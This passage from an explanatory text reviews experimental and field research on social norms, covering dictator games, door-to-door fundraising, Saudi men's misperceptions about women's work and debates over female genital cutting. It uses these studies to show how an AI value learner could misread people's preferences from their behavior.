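An example with invented ratings shows how this could explain List's result. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 and γ is 3. In an ordinary $10 game, sharing equally is rated +1 and giving nothing is rated −1. Sharing is then worth 5 + 3 = 8 and giving nothing is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the dictator shares. Now suppose she can also take $1 from the stranger. Taking is rated −1, and the rating of giving nothing rises to −0.2. Taking is worth 11 − 3 = 8, but giving nothing is now worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4, so the option to take leads her to give nothing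 even though she doesn't use it.

Krupka and Weber found that differences in the ratings could explain almost all of the surprising changes in behavior across the experiments they examined, including some by other researchers. Raters judged equal sharing the most appropriate choice in every version, but they judged the alternatives more harshly in some versions than in others. Across experiments, dictators were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. In this account, people have a stable preference for acting appropriately rather than for any particular division of money.

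The ratings also don't seem to depend on who has something to gain. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a follow-up with the same main title, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people and found that the ratings were stable across the three roles.

But Krupka and Weber's formula does not include empirical expectations. It would predict the same gift even from a dictator who knew that nobody else shared, as long as people still agreed that sharing was appropriate. Bicchieri and Xiao's results suggest that this prediction would often be wrong.

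### Leaving before anyone asks

In ordinary life, people can often avoid situations in which others expect them to give, as the Ik did when they mended their roofs at night. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, let dictators take a fixed payment and leave, in which case the potential recipient would never hear about the game. When the payment equaled the amount to be divided, about half of the people who would otherwise have shared left.

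Lazear and colleagues distinguish willing sharers, who are glad to have the chance to share, from reluctant sharers, who share but would prefer not to face the choice. In the standard game the two look the same. The size of a gift is not a reliable way to tell them apart either, because some of the most generous dictators also left when they could.

Some people will even pay to avoid dividing the money. Lazear and colleagues cite an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes in which about a third of dictators preferred leaving with $9 to dividing $10 with an anonymous recipient. No preference about final amounts of money can explain that choice, because a selfish person would stay and keep all $10, and someone who cared even slightly about the stranger would stay, keep at most $9 and give away the rest. But the choice makes sense for the norm-following dictator whose *k* is 2. Staying is worth 5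 to her because she will share equally, while leaving is worth 9 if she thinks the norm does not apply to people who were never in the game.

The price of entering also affects who shares. When Lazear and colleagues paid people extra to play, more people played and the total amount given rose. But the average gift fell, because the payment mostly attracted people who gave nothing and the least generous of the reluctant sharers. Those who had shared the most were the hardest to win back. When people had to pay to play, few did, but those who did gave a lot.

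The reluctance remained even when dictators had reason to be grateful to the recipient. In another experiment, the recipient first had a chance to share $2 with the future dictator. Dictators who had received some of that money gave more in return, but the option to leave reduced giving by about as much as before.

These experiments do not show why people were reluctant. Lazear and colleagues list social pressure, shame, guilt and a wish not to hurt the other person's feelings as possible reasons. They also mention a dislike of inequality that people feel only while they are in the game, in which case inequity aversion could still explain the results, but it would depend on the situation. A value learner can still use the decision to enter to help distinguish people who want to give from those who give only when they have to choose.

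### Fundraisers at the door

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested the same idea on 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Fundraisers went door to door for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity in another state. One group of households received no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the time of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to check if they did not want to be disturbed.

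The plain flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9%, from a baseline of 41%. The flyer with the box reduced it by 23%, counting those who checked the box. People who enjoy giving should have made sure to be at home, or sent a check if they couldn't be, but only one of the 7,668 households gave by mail or online.

The plain flyer did not reduce the share of households that gave. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that some people stayed home to give while others stayed away to avoid giving, and that the two effects roughly canceled out. But the flyer with the box reduced the share of households giving to the hospital by 28%, from a baseline of 7%, and the share giving to the other charity by 40%, from 5%. Nearly all of the decline came from donations of $10 or less.

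To estimate how the visits affected people's welfare, the researchers built a model in which households may enjoy giving but also dislike refusing someone at the door. The discomfort is greatest when they give nothing and falls steadily until the gift reaches an acceptable amount, much like the penalty in Bicchieri's formula. A separate experiment offered 11,900 households different payments for answering a survey, which helped measure how readily people change their plans to meet or avoid a visitor.

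The estimated cost of giving nothing was $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. Suppose a $10 gift removes the pressure completely, so each dollar given to the hospital removes 37.5 cents of it. Suppose also that a household gets 80 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar it gives the hospital. The household then has three possible outcomes.

| What happens | Effect on the household's welfare |
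|---|---|
| Nobody visits | $0 |
| Someone visits and the household gives nothing | −$3.75 |
| Someone visits and the household gives $10 | −$10 + $8 = −$2 |

The household gives $10, although it would have paid up to $2 to avoid the visit. A value learner that observed only the donation would conclude that giving $10 was worth at least $10 to the household, but it was worth $8.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. A visit reduced a household's welfare by an average of $1.10 for the hospital and $0.44 for the other charity. Hospital visits reduced welfare more because refusing a well-liked charity was more unpleasant, which outweighed the pleasure of those who were happy to give. After expenses, the campaign raised only $0.24 per household for the hospital and nothing for the other charity.

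Other explanations are possible. A flyer might make a charity look less worthy, but that would not easily explain why only small donations fell. People might be willing to give but dislike spending time with a fundraiser, but then more of them should have given online. The dollar estimates depend on the model, so they are less certain than the finding that people avoided the visits. They also apply to unsolicited requests at the door and may not hold for gifts people plan themselves.

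The experiment provides strong evidence of reluctant giving, but only indirect evidence of a social norm. Nobody asked the households what they thought their neighbors gave or the fundraiser expected. Some people may find it hard to refuse someone face to face, even if they think no rule requires them to give.

### Stable social preferences or norms

Bicchieri and Sontuoso argue that researchers should not conflate social preferences with social norms. In their account, social preferences are mostly stable attitudes toward a principle the theorist chose in advance, such as equality. Social norms are solutions that particular groups have reached in particular situations, and people's preference for following them depends on what they expect of one another. In some models of social preferences, people may be fair only to those they believe will be fair to them, but these models still assume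 that everyone has the same idea of fairness.

Inequity aversion is simple because it needs no information about expectations, and it explains much of the evidence on how people divide money. It also fits some results that researchers have discussed in terms of norms. In a trust game by Xiao and Bicchieri, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player could send money to another, who could then return some of it. Most people who received money returned some when both players had started with the same amount, but most returned nothing when the sender had started with twice as much, so that returning money would have increased inequality. An inequity-averse person would do the same. The encyclopedia's interpretation is that people who face two possible rules, equality and returning favors, choose the one that benefits them.

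The norm account better explains why behavior changes when the final amounts of money stay the same, as happens when researchers add an option to take money or tell dictators what others did. It also better explains why some people pay to leave. Its weakness is that researchers can explain any behavior by citing a norm, which is why it matters that Krupka and Weber measured norms independently.

Results from the *ultimatum game* are harder to interpret. It works like the dictator game, except that the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. In a version by Bicchieri and Chavez, the first player could offer to split $10 equally, offer to keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin flip decide between the two. Most participants thought that others considered both the equal split and the coin flip fair. First players chose the coin most often when the recipient could see that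 they had done so. When the recipient could not tell whether an $8 and $2 split came from the coin, that split became the most common choice.

Someone who valued fair procedures for their own sake would have flipped the coin in either case. But first players also had a strategic reason to exploit the uncertainty, since a recipient who thinks a bad offer may have come from a coin flip might be less likely to reject it.

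In *Fairness and Social Norms* (2008), Daniel Hausman praises Bicchieri's theory of norms but argues that it needs a theory of fairness to explain the results of ultimatum game experiments. Bicchieri can explain why people reject low offers, since those who are sensitive to a norm dislike being the victim when someone breaks it. But her formula takes the norm as given, so it doesn't explain why people so often think they owe one another an equal split, or why they find that expectation legitimate. Part of the reason may be that many people care about fairness before they form any expectations. If so, a value learner that attributed all sharing to norms would miss a real preference for fairness.

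Hausman also criticizes how Bicchieri incorporates norms into preferences. One limitation is that the formula's penalty for breaking a rule depends on how much other people lose by it, so there is no penalty when nobody else loses. That fits sharing money, but not a pedestrian who waits at a red light on an empty street.

### Whose attitudes make a norm

Bicchieri looks at conditional preferences, while Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood look at people's own attitudes and at whether the group knows that many members share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these attitudes can be judgments, feelings or expectations. Brennan and colleagues argue that the main function of a norm is to make people accountable to one another, so that they can praise those who follow a principle and blame those who break it.

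The two definitions can give different results for the same group of dictators. Suppose that 70 out of 100 think people should share, and everyone knows this, but nobody would share under any circumstances. The group has a norm of sharing under Brennan and colleagues' definition but not under Bicchieri's, because nobody has a conditional preference for following the rule. Conversely, a rule that people follow but privately reject can be a norm for Bicchieri but not for Brennan and colleagues.

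Bicchieri's definition seems more useful for predicting gifts. Some dictators heard that most people approved of generosity but acted selfishly. This is roughly the situation that Brennan and colleagues describe, and the approval had no detectable effect on what these dictators gave. People's own attitudes may well be the better guide to whom they would blame.

A value learner has to identify which kind of norm it has found. A norm of sharing is direct evidence that many members of the group think sharing is right if it fits Brennan and colleagues' definition. If it fits Bicchieri's, it is evidence of what members believe about one another, and those beliefs can be mistaken, as with the norm against women working in Saudi Arabia.

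## Women's work in Saudi Arabia: a norm that most people privately reject

In a national survey of young married men in Saudi Arabia in early 2018, 82% agreed anonymously that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but only 4% had a wife who did. By custom, husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job, so an observer who saw only how few wives worked might conclude that most of these men disapproved of women working.

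In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) interpret this as *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a 1970s study in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought that only half of other landlords would.

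### How the mistake sustains itself

Suppose a man would be happy for his wife to take a job but thinks his neighbors would look down on him for it. He keeps his opinion to himself, and she stays at home. The neighbors see this, hear no complaint, and wrongly assume that he approves of the custom. Their own wives stay at home for the same reason, but he mistakes this for evidence that the neighbors disapprove of women working.

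Drivers do not have this problem because they only need to know which side of the road others will use, and traffic is excellent evidence of that. What people do is much weaker evidence of whether they think others ought to do it.

Campus drinking is an earlier example. In four studies from 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students thought they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student. That could not be true of the students as a whole, since their own attitudes determined the average. Students made the same mistake about their friends. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. The false belief about other students seems to have changed some men's own preferences.

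Conforming may also have rewards. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) cite research in which students who binged neither too often nor too seldom were closer to their peers.

### The experiment in Riyadh

In October 2017, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with some college education, for sessions of about 30 at a hotel in Riyadh. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29.

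1. Each man answered questions on his phone, including whether women should be allowed to work outside the home.
2. He guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.
3. A random half of the men saw a chart with the true share.
4. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers.
5. Interviewers called the men three to five months later.

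Among the men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that 63% agreed, and 72% of them guessed too low.

Strictly speaking, this is milder than pluralistic ignorance. The typical man knew that most of the room agreed with him, but he overestimated the opposition. Someone who believes that 37% of his neighbors disapprove, when only 13% do, expects almost three times as many critics as he has. The misperception was worse when interviewers later asked about the neighborhood generally. Men who had not seen the chart guessed that only 44% of people there would agree.

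| Outcome | Did not see the chart | Saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife later interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home at the follow-up | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

Only the difference in employment could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 6,000 men, and the follow-up had 381. The follow-up results also depend on what husbands reported. Men who had learned that support for women working was widespread may have been more willing to mention a wife's job application.

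The chart raised sign-ups from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated support. Among those who had, sign-ups went from 31% to 28%, a change that could easily be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if men were responding to what they learned about the others, but the second group was small and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

### What the chart changed

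Persuasion is unlikely to be the main explanation for the chart's effect, though it might have persuaded some men that women should work, because men who already thought so responded about as strongly as the whole sample. The chart also had little effect on the men's estimates of how many firms had workplaces suitable for both sexes, which is evidence against the explanation that they concluded more employers would hire women.

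The experiment also helps answer whether normative expectations are necessary for a social norm, which the dictator games left open. Men who saw the chart still lived in neighborhoods where few wives worked outside the home, so they had little reason to change their empirical expectations. They did have reason to change their normative expectations, and more of them were willing to depart from the custom. This fits Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm only if they hold both expectations. The evidence would be weaker if the chart also made men expect more wives to take jobs soon, which the researchers did not measure.

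A campaign therefore has to choose carefully which facts to publicize. Bicchieri and Dimant warn that under pluralistic ignorance, telling people how common a bad practice is will reinforce it, even if they privately dislike it. A chart showing that 4% of wives worked outside the home would also have been accurate, but it might well have reduced sign-ups.

### Whether the private answers were honest

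Private answers can also mislead. The men may have said they supported women's work because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. If so, their guesses about one another could have been right. But a man who feared that his neighbors would find out his answer might have hidden his support.

Bursztyn and colleagues took several precautions. Every other chair faced backward so that nobody could read a neighbor's screen. Before giving his opinions, each man entered only the last three digits of his phone number. The questionnaire also included questions about unemployment insurance and the minimum wage so that those about women's work would not stand out.

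In the national survey of about 1,500 men, the researchers also used a *list experiment*, which measures support without revealing any individual's opinion. Half the men saw three statements about the labor market and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same three plus the one about women's work. If the two groups agreed with, for example, 2.0 and 2.8 statements on average, that would imply that about 80% agreed with the extra statement. The actual estimate was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. The researchers also asked some men what others would answer and other men what others truly thought, and the guesses were nearly the same.

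These checks make it unlikely that dishonest answers explain the result. They do not show that the men wanted their own wives to work, because a man can think women should be allowed to have jobs and still prefer that his wife stay at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns for questions about how that work affects the family.

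### The same mistake in other countries

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most men and most women agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated this support. On average, 91% of people agreed, but the average guess was about 21 percentage points lower. People underestimated men's support by 29 points and women's by 13.

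In most countries, as in Riyadh, people underestimated the size of the majority but still believed it was a majority. But Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) point out in another version of the paper that more than 80% of men in Tanzania and Turkey agreed, while people there believed that only a minority of men did.

Silence may be one cause of these errors. In a 2020 survey of 703 married Saudi men, 59% said that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should be allowed to work. Men underestimated support by 40 points if their friends and relatives discussed it very rarely, and by 4 points if their friends and relatives discussed it very often. But a man who thinks his friends are conservative may avoid the subject, so the error could also cause the silence.

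The 60-country study suggests that people may also make this mistake when nobody is hiding their opinion. It found that people tend to overestimate support for whichever view is less common. For example, Canadians believed that nearly 70% of women in Canada wanted employers to give women priority for leadership positions, but most Canadian women did not. News reports that give both sides equal time could have this effect, as could a habit of guessing near the middle when unsure. The average guess in Riyadh was 63%, about two thirds of the way from the true 87% to an even split, so an underestimate of that size does not by itself show that people were concealing their opinions.

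Correcting misperceptions of support for women's work has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2025) studied 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá, where almost everyone supported working mothers but underestimated how many others did. Men who received accurate information about this support were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to nominate their wives, rather than themselves, for a career course. Their private attitudes did not change, which suggests that such information can change behavior without persuading anyone. Women's own choices about the course did not change, perhaps because many already wanted it. In the 2026 version of the study, Boltz and colleagues report that the effects were concentrated among women already active in the labor market, so the correction did little for those furthest from having a job.

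Researchers are testing a similar correction with 25,000 married couples in India, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Correcting Men's Misperceptions of Beliefs about Gender*. That sample should be large enough to detect the kind of effect on employment that the Riyadh study was too small to find.

### What a value learner would infer

Suppose a wife's job outside the home is worth 1 to a household, apart from what others think. Disapproval reduces this value by 10 times the share of other men who the husband believes disapprove. If he believes 37% do, the job's total value is 1 − 3.7 = −2.7. In a second household, nobody cares what others think, but the job itself is worth −2.7. With these invented values, the softmax rule with σ = 1 gives the following chances that the wife takes the job.

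| Household | If he believes 37% disapprove | If he believes 13% disapprove | If he believes nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the job but fears disapproval | 6% | 43% | 73% |
| Does not want the job | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A value learner that ignored the husband's beliefs would assign the job a reward of −2.7 in both households. That has the wrong sign for the first household, where the job is worth +1 when nobody's opinion matters.

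As with Ben's trays, watching more households would not correct the error, because both explanations predict that 6% of wives will work as long as husbands overestimate disapproval. The men in Riyadh had watched their neighbors for years and still underestimated their support for women working.

In the real data, few wives worked outside the home, yet most men thought that women should be allowed to, so inferring men's opinions from behavior would give the wrong answer. The evidence about what men wanted for their own wives is less clear. Even among those who saw the chart, 68% chose $5 over the job service. Some may have wanted their wives at home, while others may have doubted that the service would help or still worried about what people outside the room would think.

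### Husbands' answers and wives' preferences

The Riyadh experiment measured husbands' opinions and choices, and Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the wives. A wife whose husband signed her up may have wanted a job for years, or may not have wanted one at all. The paper cites a poll in which 92% of Saudi women supported women working outside the home, but neither the poll nor the husbands' answers show whether a particular woman wants a job herself. A learner also cannot rely on a husband to know what his wife wants, since *Norms Behind Closed Doors* finds that partners frequently misperceive each other's views.

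In a second Saudi experiment, a survey company offered 291 women a choice between a day of making calls from home for 200 riyals and a day of interviewing people in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus transportation. Before they chose, a random half heard that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%. According to the company's records, the share who turned up for the mall job rose from 15% to 27%, so this result does not depend on self-reports.

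Two thirds of the women who heard about men's support still chose a lower-paid job they could do at home. They may have preferred working from home, had children to look after, or known that their own husbands were among the 18% who did not agree.

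## Female genital cutting: a dispute over convention and social norm

Researchers disagree about whether families who practice female genital cutting are responding to what others do, to what others approve of, or to neither. The practice involves removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for nonmedical reasons. It has no known health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death. Save the Children (2026) reports that it affects roughly 230 million women and girls, including 98% of those aged 15 to 49 in Somalia.

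In the simplest models, if cutting is a convention, we would expect nearly everyone in a community to practice it or almost no one to, and a community could switch quickly between the two. If each family acts on its own beliefs, the simplest models predict neither this all-or-nothing pattern nor rapid switching.

### The parallel with footbinding

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) argued that female genital cutting is a convention, comparing infibulation, its most severe common form, with Chinese footbinding. In infibulation, the cutter removes external tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. In footbinding, families bent a young girl's toes under and wrapped her feet tightly to keep them about four inches long. Footbinding lasted roughly a thousand years and survived an imperial ban in 1665, then collapsed within a generation.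 In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

Mackie thinks footbinding and female genital cutting both began with rulers who kept many women and wanted to be sure that the children were theirs. Families who hoped to marry their daughters upward copied the rulers' households, and families below copied them. The practices continued after those households were gone because people had come to believe that no respectable man would marry an uncut girl or one with natural feet, so a family that stopped alone would hurt its daughters' chances of marriage. Mackie compares this to a theater where the front row stands up, so everyone behind has to stand too, and anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

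From 1874, Chinese reform societies asked parents to pledge that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise ensured that members' daughters had men they could marry. The reformers also explained the harm of footbinding and pointed out that the rest of the world did not do it. Mackie proposed similar pledges against cutting, and later learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning in Malicounda, had come up with the idea without having heard of the theory.

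But a practice can also end quickly without a pledge. The anthropologist Hill Gates interviewed Chinese women and found that almost none remembered a campaign against footbinding. She also found that the practice was more common where girls could do useful work with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and argues that it declined when factory goods made that work less valuable. If so, many families may have stopped at about the same time because they all faced the same change. Mackie replies that her account is compatible with his and that reformers may have influenced the countryside indirectly.

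### What a marriage convention predicts

*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, expresses the marriage argument as a simple model. (*Science* published the study in 2015 as *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*.) Each family either cuts its daughters and wants cut wives for its sons, or does neither. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same practice. A successful marriage adds *b* to a family's welfare, and cutting subtracts *c*, which is less than *b* and includes the daughter's pain and the risk to her health.

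If a share *q* of the other families cut, a family's expected payoff is *qb* − *c* from cutting and (1 − *q*)*b* from not cutting. Cutting has the higher expected payoff when *q* is greater than (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*).

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, so the threshold is 60%. If everyone else cuts, a family gets 8 by cutting and 0 by refusing, so nobody refuses, even though every family would get 10 if nobody cut. Universal cutting and universal refusal are both coordination equilibria. If slightly more than 40% of families stopped together, the others would do better by stopping too.

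Education lowers the share of families who would have to stop. If families come to believe that *c* is 6, the threshold rises to 80%, and slightly more than 20% would be enough. Until that many stop, a family still gets 4 by cutting and 0 by refusing, so a campaign could change every parent's mind without preventing any girl from being cut. Mackie therefore advised reformers to measure progress by attitudes instead of behavior.

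The model has no stable mixture of cutting and refusing. At exactly 60%, the two are equally good, but a slight change in either direction would grow until everyone cuts or no one does. Communities should therefore have cutting rates close to 0 or 100%, with a jump from low to high when they are ordered by rate.

### Henna and medical exams in Sudan

Efferson and colleagues looked for that jump in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They did not want to rely on asking parents, who might guess that the interviewer opposed cutting. Families there usually cut girls before they start school at six, often during the summer vacation just before. They almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time when she is young. Traces stay on her toenails for several weeks.

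In June and July 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls, nearly all of those starting school in 45 communities. During the usual medical exam, doctors also asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

In one community, every girl had been cut. The others had intermediate rates, which rose without a jump when the researchers put the communities in order. The researchers compared three statistical models. The first gave all communities the same underlying rate, the second allowed one low rate and one high rate, and the third let every community differ. The third received more than 99.9% of the weight of evidence. The two-rate model was rather strict, since communities with the same convention could still differ somewhat, but a looser version would also have to account for the lack of a jump.

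Efferson and colleagues conclude that cutting and non-cutting families routinely live next door to each other, so whole communities cannot be trapped in the way the simple model describes. They do not claim that marriage prospects are irrelevant to every family.

A girl whom the doctors recorded as uncut could still have been cut later, though this seems to be unusual in Gezira. The communities might also have been shifting from one convention to the other. This is hard to rule out with data from a single summer, because the convention theory does not specify how long the shift should take.

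### Families with different thresholds

The simple model assumes that all families switch at the same point. Suppose instead that a village has 100 families. Thirty never cut, 20 will stop once at least 20 families are not cutting, and 50 will stop only once at least 80 are not. The first 30 lead the next 20 to stop, but the change ends there because 50 is short of the 80 that the remaining families require. The cutting rate stays at 50%, although 70 of the 100 families are responding to what others do. An observer would see the same rate if half the families wanted cutting and half did not, whatever their neighbors did.

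The difference would matter to anyone organizing a pledge. A pledge that recruited 10 of the remaining families would bring the number that had stopped to 60, and nobody else would follow. If it recruited 30, the number would reach 80 and the last 20 families would stop too. In the village where families ignore their neighbors, no number of recruits would persuade the rest to stop. Sonja Vogt, who co-wrote the Sudan study, warned in a University of Zurich news release that a declaration might only gather families already inclined to stop.

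Novak (2017), in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, tested the idea of different thresholds with data on 7,500 women from Burkina Faso. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*, report that some communities in this research seemed to have a tipping point and others did not. They caution that neither the Sudanese nor the Burkinabe data can show what a family would do if its neighbors changed, because both are observational.

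Another reply, that people may look for spouses outside their village, doesn't help the convention account much, because a marriage network that covered several villages should bring all of them to the same practice. Separate networks within one village could produce a mixture, with one group cutting and the other not. Efferson and colleagues therefore asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage over the other family's cutting practices. In every community, some said yes and others said no. They extended their model to let families be choosy or flexible and sort themselves into separate networks, but the model still had no stable mixture of cutting and non-cutting families.

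They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures whether people more readily connect drawings of cut or uncut girls with positive words. Two networks with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. This evidence is weaker than the missing jump because it depends on people coming to approve of whatever their network practices, and Mackie's account allows people to practice what they oppose. He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students in which 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish cutting, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters.

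### Honor, purity and sanctions

Mackie took those answers as a sure sign of a bad convention, but a social norm would explain them equally well. Parents may go along with cutting because they fear others will condemn them. Mackie had adopted this broader view by 2009 in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, which describes cutting as a social norm sustained partly by rewards and punishments.

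Bicchieri and Marini (2015), in *Female Genital Mutilation*, respond to the Sudan study by arguing that cutting can be a custom in one group, a convention in another and a social norm in a third. They accept that cutting may not coordinate marriages everywhere, but families who practice it may still share expectations about purity, honor and fidelity, and may punish those who refuse.

The dispute is partly about labels. Mackie's original account classifies the refusal to marry an uncut girl as a failure to coordinate. Bicchieri and Marini classify it as a sanction when people see being uncut as a sign of poor morals.

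Cutting rates are weaker evidence against a social norm than against a marriage convention, because different groups in one village may enforce different rules. Asking people what they expect of others gives better evidence. In *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) asked 5,163 adults in nine neighboring areas. Only 6.3% said they would want a daughter or daughter-in-law cut. Of these, 78% thought others in their area would disapprove if a family arranged it, and 3% thought others would approve.

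Expecting approval does not appear to be why these people want cutting. They were more likely to want it if someone they chatted with, respected or borrowed money from wanted it too, which could reflect influence or just similarity. But cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people may have hidden their support. An earlier study in the same population used indirect questions and estimated support at 22%. The survey also came after a steep decline in cutting. In 2010, 90% of married women there reported that they had been cut. The remaining supporters may never have needed their neighbors' approval, even if it once mattered to those who have since stopped.

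The evidence on marriage is mixed as well. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a study of an Egyptian radio campaign about the health effects of cutting. Women whom the campaign had reached as girls were 13% less likely to be cut, and grooms' families paid 25% less for them, which suggests that those families valued cutting. But *Does it matter what others think?* (Gichohi, Kotsadam et al., 2025) cites research in rural Ethiopia that found no significant link between cutting and bride price. Marriage prospects may therefore do more to sustain cutting in some countries than in others.

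### A milder form replaces infibulation in Somalia

Parents can also choose a less severe form of cutting. In Somalia, "Sunna" cutting has largely replaced infibulation since the 1990s. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* whether Sunna cutting is a step toward no cutting or a new norm that will last.

In their model, an option's total value is how much parents value it apart from others' reactions, minus the social penalty from people who choose differently. Suppose parents value infibulation at 0, Sunna at 2 and no cutting at 4 before any penalty. Where everyone infibulates, let the penalty be 1 for Sunna and 5 for no cutting. The totals are then 0 for infibulation, 1 for Sunna and −1 for no cutting, so families move to Sunna.

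Whether families then stop cutting altogether depends on how Sunna families treat those who don't cut. If the penalty for not cutting is 1, not cutting is worth 3 and Sunna is worth 2, so families stop. If the penalty is 3, not cutting is worth only 1, so they stay with Sunna.

The Somali data suggest that families will stay with Sunna cutting. However, *Changing Harmful Norms* (La Ferrara, 2025) reports a simulation in which a policy moved 10% of people from Sunna to no cutting, and the rest eventually followed. This is a prediction of the estimated model that nobody has yet observed.

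Most families have given up the most harmful form of cutting, but the national rate of cutting is still 98%. A value learner trained on data that lists girls only as cut or uncut would detect almost none of this change.

### Trials that changed expectations

The same research group ran a trial with more than 8,000 people in 141 Somali communities. Participants at community meetings voted anonymously on whether to abandon infibulation and guessed how the others had voted. On average, they overestimated support for infibulation, much as the men in Riyadh overestimated opposition to women working. The researchers then randomly assigned communities to one of four conditions. In the first, the meeting ended. In the second, participants heard the result of the vote. In the third, those in favor of abandoning infibulation stepped into a circle in front of everyone. In the fourth, participants heard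 the result, and then those in favor of abandoning infibulation stepped into the circle.

In *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues report that hearing the result reduced the probability of infibulation by 39% two years later. Some parents switched to Sunna, but the share of daughters who were uncut and whose parents planned to keep them uncut also rose, from 3.6% to 6.8%.

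Public declarations reduced infibulation only in communities where people already expected support for abandoning it. Where they expected little support, fewer people stepped into the circle to declare their own, and seeing so few there may have confirmed their fear that support was low. A public declaration can therefore fail even when most people privately agree with it.

These results fit a social norm better than a simple custom, because the announcement contained no new information about health or religion. They do not clearly distinguish a social norm from a convention because, as in Riyadh, the announcement may also have changed what people expected others to do.

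Results from Ethiopia are less clear. Gichohi and colleagues surveyed 3,145 parents and found that almost half of those who opposed cutting had at least one cut daughter. About two and a half years later, interviewers told a random group of parents how many people in a nearby community opposed it. Fathers became 8 percentage points less likely to plan to cut a daughter, but mothers' plans did not change. The effect on fathers was only partly robust to corrections for testing several outcomes. Their reported beliefs about local support did not change either, so it is unclear why the message worked.

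In Sierra Leone, cutting is part of Bondo, the ceremony through which girls enter a women's society. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a trial of two programs there. One organized discussions of the advantages and disadvantages of cutting, including its effects on health. The other encouraged communities to keep the ceremony but replace the cut with a different sign. After three years, each program had made girls 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to be cut, a relative reduction of about 23%. Some families apparently wanted the ceremony more than the cut, and others may have changed their minds about the cut.

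### What parents privately want

The classifications imply different private wishes and therefore different interventions.

| If cutting is a... | What parents privately want | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | A cut daughter, because they think cutting is healthy, clean or part of their identity | Changing those beliefs or offering an alternative, one family at a time if necessary |
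| Convention | An uncut daughter, if she could still marry well | Getting enough families to stop together |
| Social norm | Possibly an uncut daughter, but they fear condemnation or accept others' expectations | Changing what families believe others do and approve of |
| Moral norm | A cut daughter, because they think it is right or that their religion requires it | Persuading parents that it is wrong or that their religion does not require it |

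If a value learner saw every family cut its daughters and assumed the marriage model, it could infer only that parents value a successful marriage at least as much as they mind the harm (*b* ≥ *c*). A village where only some families cut their daughters would rule out the simplest version of the model but would still not settle what the parents want, as the example with 100 families shows. The Somali trial is more informative because it changed what parents believed about one another and recorded what they did afterward.

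Even parents who want their daughters cut may want it for the girls' sake. Mackie said in UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10* that parents cut their daughters "because they love their daughters" and would stop for the same reason.

### The girls do not choose

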